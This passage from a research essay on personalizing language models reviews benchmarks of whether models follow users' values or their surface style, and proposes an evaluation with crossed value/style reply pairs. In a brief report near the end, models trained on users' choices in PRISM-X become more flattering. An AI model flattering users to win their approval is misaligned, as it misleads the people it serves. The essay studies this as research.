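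3. Swap the features. The model now sees a tool with v₁ and s₂ and another with v₂ and s₁, and predicts which one the user would pick.

In one printed example, the user is choosing a legal assistant. The tools this user picked all try to avoid harm and send frequent updates, while the rejected ones correct past errors and send updates only when necessary. In the test question, one tool avoids harm but sends few updates, and the other corrects errors but sends frequent updates.

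The score is the Deep Value Generalization Rate (DVGR), the share of test questions on which the model picks the tool with the user's value:

DVGR = (1/K) Σₖ 1[choice k = (v₁, s₂)],

where K is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 if the model made that choice and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores 0. Random guessing gives 0.5.

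The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and five are from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o proposed the surface features. Crowdworkers rated how shallow they were, how evenly people would split on them and how widely they applied, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20 of the 38 pairs. They combined values and features in 400 ways across eight areas of work, including healthcare, finance and law. They tested each combination with ten questions at each of three history lengths (5, 20 and 40 choices), for a total of 12,000 questions, although the results list the shortest history as four choices.

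Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had an average DVGR of 0.30, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. The length of the history made almost no difference, with scores of 0.31 for the shortest history and 0.30 for the two longer ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, which scored higher in three of five comparisons within the same model family.

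Ashkinaze and colleagues then tried two other prompts on a sample of about 1,300 questions. One had the model write a short rationale before it answered (chain of thought). The other told the model to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

| DVGR | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
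| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| All nine models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Chain of thought made things worse, perhaps because the rationales often mentioned the surface features. The rationales were limited to 50 words, so this was a weak test of longer reasoning.

Models followed some values more often than others, with a DVGR of 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). In an exploratory analysis, models were more likely to follow values that they rated as unpopular or as easy to distinguish from other values.

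### What a score of 0.30 means

The test question has no correct answer, because choosing by value and choosing by surface feature both predict all of the user's past choices perfectly. The likelihood ratio between the two rules is therefore 1, so by Bayes' theorem the odds stay where they began, whether the model sees five examples or forty. More examples could help a model work out which value the choices have in common, but not whether the user chose by that value. The flat scores are therefore no sign of a failure to learn, since even a perfect reasoner would not change its belief about which rule the user follows.

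The DVGR measures the assumption a model starts with. Ashkinaze and colleagues largely accept this, describing the test as a way to measure models' inductive biases. They also note that predicting the value is not always reasonable. Someone who has picked the tool with frequent updates forty times may really want frequent updates.

Language models do not always follow the most superficial pattern in their examples, and which pattern they follow depends on which features compete. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same design, gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The test texts then separated the features,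 for example with positive restaurant reviews. The models strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length and final punctuation.

Instructing the models to follow the user's values raised the average DVGR by just three points. If the low DVGR were only a matter of starting assumptions, the instruction should have removed most of the problem. However, it did not name the value, so the models still had to infer it from the user's choices. In the study by Si and colleagues, the instructions described the feature to use. They raised one model's use of the less favoured feature from 30.5% to 54.7% on average, though the model still relied on sentiment when told to use punctuation. The small effect in the Deep Value Benchmark therefore suggests that the models also have trouble identifying the value, which is how Ashkinaze and colleagues explain it.

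The wording of the options may add to that trouble. The prompt that generated them prohibited using the values' names but not the surface features' names. In the legal example, phrases about frequent or minimal updates make the feature obvious. The values are much harder to tell apart, since avoiding mistakes and correcting inaccuracies sound alike. One of the past choices also presents regular updates as a way to prevent problems, which ties the surface feature to the value it is supposed to compete with.

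People might also find these questions difficult, but nobody has measured this. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two human checks on the options. In the first, 20 people were told which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the tool with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the second, participants were given the two tools' combinations of value and feature, and matched each tool to its combination correctly in 98% of 210 trials. Both checks used the original pairings, so value and feature never conflicted, and participants did not have to infer anything from a history. LLMs scored 95% and 99% on the same two tasks. These are the only tasks that both people and models attempted, and the models did at least as well, so the score of 0.30 is not evidence that models are worse than people at generalizing values.

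The result is also limited evidence about style, because only some of the surface features concern wording, such as formal or informal forms of address. Others concern how a tool behaves, such as whether it adapts to the user or how often it gives feedback, and a user could have practical reasons to care about those. Crowdworkers rated the full set of candidate features only slightly shallow, with an average of 0.34 on a scale from −2 (a deep value) to 2 (a shallow preference). The simulated users also choose between tools and write nothing themselves, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would put a user's writing style ahead of the user's values.

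Finally, the nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and in the main test they had to answer without reasoning first. No one appears to have published a rerun on the much stronger models that have replaced them.

### When the user's values and style preferences are both stated

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges act on a user's values when the prompt states them, so the models don't have to infer them. It used 18 value profiles, each a different combination of answers to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions. It crossed these with 16 style profiles to create 288 simulated users. The style profiles covered every combination of four choices: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

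For each of 24 questions, such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite answers to a survey item, then rewrote both in all 16 styles. Value and style therefore vary independently and can agree or conflict, unlike in Personalized RewardBench, which is designed to keep style the same in both answers. Six judges (four general-purpose LLMs and two trained reward models) had to pick the reply that suited the user.

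The best judge was right in slightly under 75% of comparisons when the prompt included the full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style. When the prompt included only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the judges struggle to find the part of a profile that matters for a given question.

The 99% accuracy is largely a result of how the conversations were selected. To make sure that the replies expressed the intended values and styles, the researchers kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when it had just the relevant facts. This removed the items that were hard even in that condition. The drop to 75% is still informative, because it shows that the additional statements made solvable items harder. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in PrefEval, where models often failed to use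 a user's preference that was in the conversation.

In the most relevant comparisons, one reply fitted the user's values better, but only the other was in their preferred style. The prompt did not say which should take priority. All six judges favoured style, by an average margin of 32.83 percentage points, which means they chose the reply in the preferred style about two times in three. The largest margin was 46.6 points.

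Ghate and colleagues also tested profiles with four value statements and four style statements, in case the 200 value statements had diluted one another while the four style statements stood out. The judges still favoured style, even though at least one of the four value statements was relevant to the question.

This result supports the Deep Value Benchmark where it is weakest, because the models could read the user's values instead of having to guess them. But this experiment has no correct answer either. The user states both preferences without ranking them, and because the researchers assigned the style preferences artificially, no real person can say which matters more. The two replies may also sometimes differ little in how well they fit the user's values. On abortion, for instance, the worse fit may just be a more neutral reply. The experiment therefore shows only how the models behave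 by default, and the judges became more accurate when the prompt specified which kind of preference came first.

Chain of thought also had a different effect than in the Deep Value Benchmark. When the prompt included the user's values, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini by five to six points and that of a small Qwen model by two to four, though it did not help the other two LLMs. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini quoted the user's statement that God was not important in their life and then picked the secular reply, which it had missed without the reasoning. A model can look up a stated value in this way, but the prompts in the Deep Value Benchmark contain no stated values, and the most quotable details of the user's past choices are the surface features.

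### Using and inferring values from surveys

If irrelevant statements are part of the problem, a system could remove them first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, do this with a simple formula. A questionnaire gives each user a score uᵥ for each of 19 values, measured relative to the user's own average. For every request, an LLM rates the relevance rᵥ of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

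sᵥ = uᵥ · rᵥ,

and puts the two values with the highest products into the prompt. It also lists relevant values that the user considers unimportant. If Robin asked about the heating bill, fairness would score highly on both counts, while Robin's attitude to tradition would drop out because it has no bearing on the question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on 1,501 dilemmas with 152 profiles selected from a survey of 959 Americans. Replies based on the selected values matched users' priorities better than replies based on all 19 values. Both conditions used the same questionnaire, so the gain came from choosing what to show the model. But the study did not test cases where users' values and style preferences conflicted, so it does not show whether a more focused prompt would also overcome the judges' preference for style.

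Most users will never fill in a long questionnaire, so *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's values from a few answers and predicts the person's other answers. It compresses the answers into a vector and uses the vector to steer a small language model. Poddar and colleagues' variational method compresses choices between responses in much the same way. *VISTA* also picks the most informative question to ask next and stops when further questions would add little. On American and British data from the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire on average and kept 94% of the gain it achieved with all the answers.

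The part of the system that infers values predicted unseen survey answers 8.7 points more accurately than a control with no information about the person, even for people it had not seen in training. On a second survey, about opinions and general beliefs about the world, the benefit was small for every method tested. Everyone reads the same survey statements, so a respondent's writing style cannot help predict whether they will agree that religion is important. A method can therefore learn something about individual values from choices when the data contain no information about style. It may have learned which answers tend to go together, such as those on religion and abortion, but that is close to what psychologists mean by a value profile.

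### When users' aims shape both their questions and their choices

Survey respondents all answer the same questions, but people who use an assistant write their own. This introduces a confound that checking the replies would not reveal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized topics and like the jargon-filled replies they get. Their expertise influences both what they ask and what they prefer. A reward model trained on such data gets examples of detailed replies winning on specialized questions, but little evidence about what a layperson would want from the same question.

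In the language of causal inference, the user's aim C is a confounder, a common cause of the prompt X and of the user's choice. If a model knows C, it can correct for this, but only under a condition called overlap. For every aim c and every combination of text features z, the data must satisfy

0 < P(Z = z | C = c),

which means that users with each aim must sometimes see each kind of text. If Robin only ever asks about football, Robin's choices contain no direct evidence about heating bills, and a model has to assume that the same preference carries over.

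Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much harm poor overlap does, using a well-known dataset of human choices between replies. In one part of the dataset, labellers chose the more helpful reply to ordinary requests. In the other, they chose the more harmless reply to attempts to draw out harmful content. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing which reply labellers would choose under the opposite aim. These labels made it possible to construct unusual pairings of users and requests, such as a user who cares about harmlessness asking an ordinary question.

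A parameter controls how common the usual pairs are in training:

ρ = P(type(X) = C),

the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's aim. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match. The researchers trained three reward models at each setting, with 30,000 examples and equal numbers for the two aims, and every model received the user's aim as an input.

The basic model simply adds the aim to its representation of the text. The two-headed model first builds a representation of the text without knowing the aim, then passes it to one of two separate scoring components, one for each aim. The adversarial model has the same two heads and an additional network that tries to guess the aim from the representation. Its training minimizes

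L_R − λ L_adv,

where L_R is the usual error in predicting choices, L_adv is the additional network's error and λ sets the balance. The representation thus improves when it predicts choices well and makes the aim hard to guess, which should remove the clue that the type of prompt provides. The table shows accuracy on new examples, in percent.

| ρ in training | Usual pairs: basic | Two heads | Adversarial | Unusual pairs: basic | Two heads | Adversarial |
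|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

As ρ rises, all three models get better at the usual pairs and worse at the unusual ones. A benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data would contain mostly usual pairs, so scores on it would rise despite the decline on unusual pairs. The classifiers trained on Bible translations had the same weakness, which showed only when every passage appeared in every translation.

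Both remedies help as long as the training data include some unusual pairs. At ρ = 0.9, about 3,000 of the 30,000 examples are unusual, and the adversarial model scores three points higher than the basic one on such pairs. At ρ = 1 there are none, and both remedies do slightly worse than the basic model. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, two explanations then fit every example, and no change to the model can supply the missing evidence.

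These models had an advantage over real systems, which would first have to work out the user's aim. The experiment also used only two aims and artificial labels for the unusual pairs. Its accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how large the problem is in ordinary use, though the direction of the effect follows from the lack of overlap.

### Partial correlations

Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case because values and surface features are never perfectly correlated in real life. A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggests that weaker correlations are also harmful. They used replies scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a user who gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and following instructions a weight of ¾. The reward models were given only the texts and the user's choices. In this experiment, ρ is an ordinary correlation coefficient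 between the differences in the two scores.

Only pairs in which one reply is more truthful and the other follows instructions better can teach a model how the user weighs the two. If the differences are normally distributed, the share of such pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ) / π,

which is 50% at ρ = 0, about 30% at ρ = 0.6 and about 14% at ρ = 0.9. Accuracy on test pairs of this kind fell from 64.5% to 59.7% and then to 57.8%. On test data with the same correlation as the training data, it only fell from 69.3% to 67.8% and 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have registered the problem. Across the whole dataset, the natural correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63. A similar correlation between the fairness of replies and their formality would make it hard to learn which of the two Robin cares about, even though some of Robin's choices would separate them.

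### Better models or better data

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a later paper by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a reward model designed to separate the reasons for a user's choice from irrelevant features such as length. The model splits its representation of a reply into two parts and computes the score from the first part alone. The second part is meant to hold the irrelevant features, and an adversarial component removes anything from it that could predict the user's choice. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models that are less sensitive to length and flattery.

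This approach has two limits for personalization. First, the training procedure moves features that predict choices into the part that determines the score. If formality always accompanies fairness in Robin's choices, formality predicts them just as well, and the procedure would not exclude it. Second, whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the user. Length may be a distraction in a model of what people in general find correct or helpful, but Robin wants short answers.

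Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also think that changing the model is not enough, and they recommend collecting different data. Developers could assign prompts at random, so that people also judge replies to questions they would not have asked. They could also show pairs of replies that differ in only one feature, or ask people to explain their choices. If Robin picked the formal reply about the heating bill and added that people with bigger rooms should pay more, that remark would be evidence that Robin chose it for its fairness rather than its formality, which twenty more choices of the same kind could not provide.

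## An evaluation that separates preference from imitation

More varied data would help test personalization methods as well as train them. The protocol proposed below borrows graded replacement histories from Romanova and colleagues, the separation of how users write from what they like to read from Spohn and colleagues, and the swapping of values and surface features from Ashkinaze and colleagues. It adds judgments by real users, because when value and style conflict in a pair, the correct answer depends on which option the user chooses.

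### Writers who also judge

Each participant would write texts and also judge replies. They would all write about the same few topics in several genres, such as a forum post about ticket prices, an email to a landlord about heating and a product review. Topic would then no longer distinguish Robin from Sam, the other fan on the forum, and a method could not succeed by learning the habits of one genre. Wegmann and colleagues held topic roughly constant by comparing people within the same Reddit conversation, but Reddit posts don't show which replies the posters would have liked.

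Participants would act as judges, choosing between replies to questions on the same topics. Researchers would first need to know each person's values and preferred style. A questionnaire can cover values. For style, participants could choose between two versions of a reply that differ only in formality, since asking them directly is less reliable. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) found that what people said they wanted from a model correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one.

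The sample also has to include people with different preferences. If every participant valued fairness, a model that always picked the fair reply would appear to have learned their preferences. So half the participants should hold a competing value, half should prefer casual replies, and half should write casually themselves. Crossing these divisions gives eight groups. If the groups are equal in size, a model with no information about the user does no better on average by favouring one value or style.

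### What PRISM and Community Alignment offer

PRISM comes close to this design. Its 1,500 participants described their values and how they wanted AI to behave, then each had about six conversations with language models. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies to each opening prompt. Two conversations were on any subject, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial.

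But participants chose their own topics, so topics and values are linked. People with different beliefs sometimes asked the same thing; for example, one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Such overlaps are too rare to replace a controlled design, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of topic complicates controlled experiments.

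PRISM also contains little writing per person. Six conversations averaging 3.4 turns each come to about 20 messages, all in one genre. The models were told to keep replies to 50 words, which limits the influence of length but leaves little room for style.

A further problem is that the replies differ too little in the values they express. If Robin never sees a reply that puts fairness first, Robin's choices cannot reveal that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on everyday prompts. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking the model for four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers also had a judge model choose among PRISM's original replies, always according to the same value. Standard training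 methods still failed to learn that value, whereas fine-tuning on the more diverse replies usually succeeded.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore used the diverse replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset with participants from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
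| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |
| Written reasons | One comment per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |
| Replies made to differ in values | No | Yes |
| Style varied independently of values | No | No |

The shared prompts let researchers compare people's choices on the same topic. The written reasons also make differences in writing style easier to see, because when ten people explain their choices among the same four replies, they produce short texts on one topic.

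*PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset for value alignment, keeps only the prompts that Community Alignment's participants wrote themselves, because those prompts are more likely to bring out values. That makes sense for adapting a model to a country's values, but the shared prompts are better for separating values from topics.

Neither dataset offers the same person's writing in several genres, or pairs in which value and style vary independently. Ghate and colleagues cite the lack of controlled variation in both as a reason for generating their own pairs. Conversation logs have a different gap, which appears in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. It used real users' chats but relied on recruited annotators, rather than those users, to judge the results. It also shows how easily a model mistakes details of a task for facts about the user. One model inferred from a request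 for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

Participants in earlier studies could supply the missing data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. When shown their original descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. A similar follow-up could ask participants for texts in new genres and have them judge specially written pairs.

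LLMs could not yet replace these people. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant using a personal profile. After reading the participant's real conversations with four models, it identified the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalized research assistants, also found that real users revealed errors that LLM judges missed.

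People are not perfectly consistent. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The protocol should therefore show participants some pairs more than once, to find out how accurately anyone could predict a person's choices.

### Comparison models

A method's accuracy means little without models that have access to less information. The protocol needs at least four:

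- **No history.** This model trains on everyone's choices but never learns who made them. It shows how far a method can get by knowing what people in general like.
- **A similar user's history.** The method receives texts by someone who writes about the same subjects. This comparison shows how much of the score depends on the user in particular.
- **Topic labels only.** The model sees a list of the subjects in the user's history. A full method that does no better may have learned nothing else.
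- **Style features only.** The model sees the user's function-word rates, sentence lengths and punctuation. Ma and colleagues used such features to describe replies, and here they would describe the user as well.

PRISM-X shows why a personalized model should be compared with one trained on everyone's pooled choices. It tested an unmodified model, a pooled model trained on the choices of all PRISM participants, and a personalized model that also learned a vector for each participant. People preferred the personalized model's first reply in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5% and the unmodified model's in 22.0%. A fourth model, which received personal information in its prompt, won the rest. Without the pooled model, the personalized model's whole lead over the unmodified model might have been attributed to personalization. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalized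 model only 1.46 points above the pooled one.

The style-only model could score well without imitating users. It might have learned, as the router of Spohn and colleagues did, that people who write in one style tend to prefer to read another. To distinguish this from imitation, the evaluation needs pairs in which the user's own style and preferred style conflict.

The evaluation should test every model on new topics and on users absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) already splits a balanced subset of PRISM into 623 familiar users and 623 new ones. In the fan fiction that Sawatphol and colleagues examined, the new topics were near-copies of the old ones, which this evaluation should avoid. Each model should get four scores, one for each combination of familiar or new users with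 familiar or new topics. A method that does well only on familiar topics has probably learned things about the user that apply only to those topics.

### Pairs that set the three matches against each other

The main test uses pairs of replies to the same question. For the flatmates' heating bill, one reply recommends the split that Robin finds fair, in which people with bigger rooms pay more. The other recommends keeping the equal split they agreed on when they moved in, which suits someone who cares most about keeping promises. Both are defensible, so a method should not be able to choose between them on general quality alone.

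Researchers would write each recommendation in both formal English and slang, at the same length. They would then pair the fair recommendation in formal English with the equal one in slang, and the fair recommendation in slang with the equal one in formal English.

For Robin, the formal reply always matches the preferred style and the casual one always matches Robin's own style. Robin's choices therefore cannot show what happens when the two styles agree. That requires someone like Sam. Suppose that Sam writes in slang, likes reading it, and shares Robin's view of fairness. Together, Robin and Sam provide all four combinations:

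| Judge | Fair reply | Equal-split reply | Matches favouring the fair reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Casual | Formal | Value, preferred style, own style |
| Sam | Formal | Casual | Value only |
| Robin | Formal | Casual | Value and preferred style |
| Robin | Casual | Formal | Value and own style |

The approach has a precedent in tests of general quality. *RightDiff* (2026) uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets substance against polish within each pair of replies. An error in one of those replies is an error for every reader, whereas in a test of personalization the better reply depends on who is reading.

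Rewriting a recommendation in a different style can alter its content, so people should confirm that both versions express the same value to the same degree. *DynaCF* (2026) offers an additional check on reward models. It changes the formatting, length or tone of the preferred response in a pair while keeping the content the same. If m is the original difference between the scores of the two responses and m′ is the difference after the rewrite, then |m − m′| measures how strongly surface features affect the model's scores.

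Researchers should take particular care to match the lengths of the replies, and include length in the analysis if they cannot match them closely. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At that rate, about 240 extra characters would triple the odds, raising an even chance of being chosen to 75%.

### A model of choice

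Logistic regression can estimate how much each kind of match affects a choice. Let P be the probability of choosing the first reply. Then

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + βᵥv + βₚp + βₒo.

Here v is +1 if the first reply matches the user's value and −1 if the second one does. The variables p and o use the same coding for which reply is in the user's preferred style and which is closer to the user's own style. The constant a captures any tendency to pick the first reply. Each β measures how strongly one kind of match shifts the choice towards the matching reply.

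Researchers should fit this equation twice, once to the method's predictions and once to the choices of the users themselves. The users' coefficients set the standard. If Robin and others often give up a fair reply for a formal one, a method that always follows values misreads them. The main patterns have these meanings:

- **βᵥ is positive for both.** The method has learned something about the users' values, and those values affect what they choose.
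- **βₚ is positive for both.** The method has learned a style preference, even if it learned it from how users write.
- **βₒ is positive for the method but near zero for the users.** The method favours replies that resemble the users' own writing, although the users don't care about the resemblance.
- **All three are near zero for the method.** Any success on ordinary data must come from something else, such as general quality or topic.
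- **A coefficient is positive for familiar users and near zero for new ones.** The method has probably memorized individuals and cannot infer the same thing from a new history.

In Robin's data, p and o always have opposite signs, so fitting the equation to that data alone gives only the difference βₚ − βₒ. In Sam's data, p and o are always equal, so fitting it to that data alone gives only the sum βₚ + βₒ. A study therefore has to recruit both kinds of user, and people like Robin, whose preferred style differs from their own, may take some effort to find.

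### Three models with the same score

In this invented example, the ordinary test data come from people like Sam, and the reply each person chose always matched that person's value, preferred style and own writing style. Three models each predict 75% of these choices. One uses only values, one only preferred style, and one only resemblance to the user's own writing.

A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. Each model therefore has one coefficient of 1.10 and two of zero. In the four kinds of crossed pair, the models pick the reply that matches the user's value at these rates:

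| Matches favouring the reply | Values model | Preferred-style model | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, preferred style, own style | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Value only | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Value and preferred style | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Value and own style | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The first row repeats the ordinary test, and the models all score the same. In the second row, which also comes from Sam, the values model scores differently from the other two, which score the same. Only Robin's pairs separate a model that has learned a style preference from one that imitates. An overall rate of value-based choices, like the one Ashkinaze and colleagues report, would not separate them either, because both models average 50%.

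To recover a coefficient, a researcher converts each percentage to log-odds. Call the four results L₁ to L₄, in the order of the table. Then

βᵥ = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4,
βₚ = (L₁ − L₂ + L₃ − L₄) / 4,
βₒ = (L₁ − L₂ − L₃ + L₄) / 4.

For the imitation model, the log-odds are 1.10, −1.10, −1.10 and 1.10, which gives βₒ = 1.10 and zero for the others.

Real models will probably combine the three. A model with coefficients of 0.5 for value, 0.4 for preferred style and 0.2 for own style would also score 75% on the ordinary data, because that score depends only on the sum of the coefficients, which is 1.10. On the crossed pairs, it would pick the value-matching reply 75%, 48%, 67% and 57% of the time.

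### How many judgments per person

The results above are averages over many pairs. To say that a method works for Robin in particular, a researcher needs enough judgments from Robin. If a method's true accuracy for one user is p, and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of a user's measured accuracy is 19.4 percentage points with 5 items and 4.3 points with 100. With 5 items, a method that guessed would still get at least four right for almost one user in five. In a study with hundreds of users, guessing would seem to work very well for dozens of them. Romanova and colleagues had about five items per user, so they could not tell who benefited.

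PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person gives a standard error of 9.9 points, and Community Alignment's 67 gives 5.3. Both figures assume that every comparison goes into the test. If half of a person's 67 comparisons serve as the user history, the standard error rises to about 7.5 points.

Even 100 items are too few for some claims. Suppose a researcher tests a method on 100 items with Robin's history and another 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is about 6.1 points, so a gain of 10 points could easily be chance. Such a gain would reach two standard errors with about 150 items in each condition. Using the same items in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.

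Detecting a large effect takes fewer crossed pairs than detecting a small one. If Robin judges 50 pairs of each kind, the preferred-style model's rates of 75% and 25% differ by 50 points, with a standard error of 8.7 points. The mixed model's rates of 67% and 57% differ by only 10 points, which is about the standard error of that difference, so Robin's data alone could not establish that the model leans towards preferred style. Researchers can run a method on as many pairs as they can write, but Robin has to read each pair and choose a reply. A hundred pairs of 100-word replies come to 20,000 words, which would take Robin more than one session to read.

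Claims about users in general depend more on testing many users than on collecting many judgments from each. Suppose true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 75%. A test with 200 users and 5 items each estimates the average with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With the same number of judgments split among 10 users, at 100 items each, the standard error is about 3.4 points. A study could therefore collect a few judgments from each of many people to estimate the average effect, and at least 100 from each member of a smaller group to study individuals. A study with only a few judgments per user should not report how many users benefited.

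### Can value and style be separated?

One objection is that style can express a value. Someone may prefer blunt replies because they value honesty, or warm ones because they value kindness. For such a person, βₚ would partly measure a value as well as style. The judges that Ghate and colleagues tested were also about three points less accurate for warmth than for other styles, perhaps because warm or cold wording interfered with the values that the replies expressed.

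To measure how serious the problem is for each feature, researchers could include pairs that make the same recommendation in different styles and ask participants why they chose as they did. If Robin says that a blunt reply is more honest, bluntness belongs with Robin's values. The main test should then use features that few participants connect with a value, such as contractions. Any feature could still reflect a value, since a person may like short replies because they consider brevity respectful of the reader's time. The boundary between the two coefficients depends on which values the researchers asked about, and they should say so when they report the results.

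The objection does not apply to βₒ in the same way, because whether a reply resembles Robin's own writing is a separate question from why Robin likes or dislikes it. Even if preferred style and value overlap, the protocol can still detect a method that copies a style the user does not want.

### Are crossed pairs too unnatural?

Another objection is that people rarely have to choose between a fair reply in slang and a less fair one in formal English. Models may behave oddly on such pairs, and their mistakes may not matter in practice.

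However, such conflicts may be common for some people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models, and the English replies of all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. A religious user who likes these models' polished style would often receive replies that have that style but express values they don't share. A method that chose replies by style would keep choosing these for that user.

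Models may behave differently on artificial pairs, but researchers can check for this. The coefficients from the crossed pairs predict a method's score on ordinary pairs. In the example, the coefficients add up to 1.10, which predicts a score of 75%. If the method actually scores 90%, either it treats the crossed pairs differently or the ordinary pairs contain a clue that the equation leaves out. Participants could also rate how natural each reply seems, and researchers could repeat the analysis without the least natural ones.

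### Limits of the protocol

The equation covers only the matches that researchers build into the pairs. A model might favour the reply about bigger rooms because it contains the word "fair", yet be unable to recognize fairness described in other words. Rewriting the replies to avoid such keywords would expose this shortcut, but other clues could remain. A positive βᵥ shows that a method's choices follow the user's values in these pairs, but not how the method represents those values internally.

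Choosing between two replies is also easier than writing one. A method could pick the fair, formal reply for Robin every time and still use slang in the replies it writes. Researchers can apply the test to a writing model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two replies, but these may not predict what the model would write itself, so Robin would also have to judge replies that the model wrote.

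Users' choices are an imperfect standard too. In PRISM-X, models trained on people's choices became more flattering, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A method could match users' coefficients exactly and still produce replies that those users would reject on reflection. Repeating the judgments months later would show whether the choices were stable, but not whether they were good for the person.

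Finally, the protocol deliberately includes equal numbers of people like Robin and people like Sam, so it cannot show how common either is. How much harm imitation does in practice depends on the actual proportions of the two groups, which would have to be estimated from a representative sample of users.
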